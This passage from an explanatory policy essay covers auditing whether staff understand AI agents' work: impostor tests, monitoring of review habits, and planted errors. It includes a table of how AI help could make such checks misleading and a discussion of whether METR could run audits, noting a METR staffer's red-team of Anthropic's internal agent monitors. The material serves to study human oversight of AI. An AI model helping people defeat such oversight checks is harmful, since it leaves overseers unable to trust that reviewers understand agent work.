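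The pilot would reveal even less about cheating, because its results wouldn't restrict releases, so staff would have little reason to cheat. A company could test whether cheating works by using impostors. Volunteers who had no part in a project would spend an evening learning about it from an AI assistant, then go through an audit as if they had done the work. If the auditors passed most of them, the company would know that passing doesn't show whether someone understood the work at the time or crammed for the audit.

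### Watching how people review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that companies monitor how people oversee agents in their daily work. A company could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people reject less of an agent's work as they get tired, and whether they ask more questions when the stakes are high. It could also plant known errors in that work and see who catches them.

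The main advantage of these signals is that they come from everyday work, which staff can't cram for. But most of them are ambiguous. An engineer who reviews a 500-line change in five minutes instead of 40 may have stopped reading the code or may have better tools, and fewer rejections may mean that the agent has improved. Planted errors are more informative because the company knows what the reviewer should find.

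AI help can defeat each approach differently:

| Approach | What it can show | How AI help could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided checks | Whether someone still has the skills to oversee AI | Coaching for a predictable test |
| Comprehension audit | Whether a team understands a particular piece of work | Rapid coaching after the notice, or "navigation" that supplies answers |
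| Monitoring of reviews | Whether people still pay attention | AI-written questions and comments |
| Planted errors in daily work | Whether someone catches faults | A second assistant finding the errors |

A company may not worry much if an engineer uses a second assistant to find planted errors, since the engineer may find real ones the same way. But passing the test this way wouldn't show that the engineer understands the errors.

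Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Staff who know the company is timing their reviews can also leave a page open without reading it. Monitoring is therefore better for deciding whom to audit than for deciding who understands. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do their underlying job without AI, which would help staff keep the skills that an audit tests.

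### Could METR run the audits?

Comprehension audits need outsiders with deep access to a company, and some outsiders already have it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Under these agreements, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

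METR has relevant experience. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private information METR could publish, so the new terms at Anthropic appear to give METR more independence.

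But access to a company's systems doesn't give METR the authority to examine its staff. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluators includes testing what people understand. METR has also been cautious about the role. Its older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says it didn't mean to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's access also depends on the companies' cooperation, which could make it awkward to fail a team just before a launch.

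METR's staff at Anthropic could therefore probably run the pilot, if Anthropic let them question its engineers. Two full-time auditors could do 22 audits in three months, though the six have other work. To run binding audits, they would also need Anthropic to commit in advance to pausing a release when a team fails.
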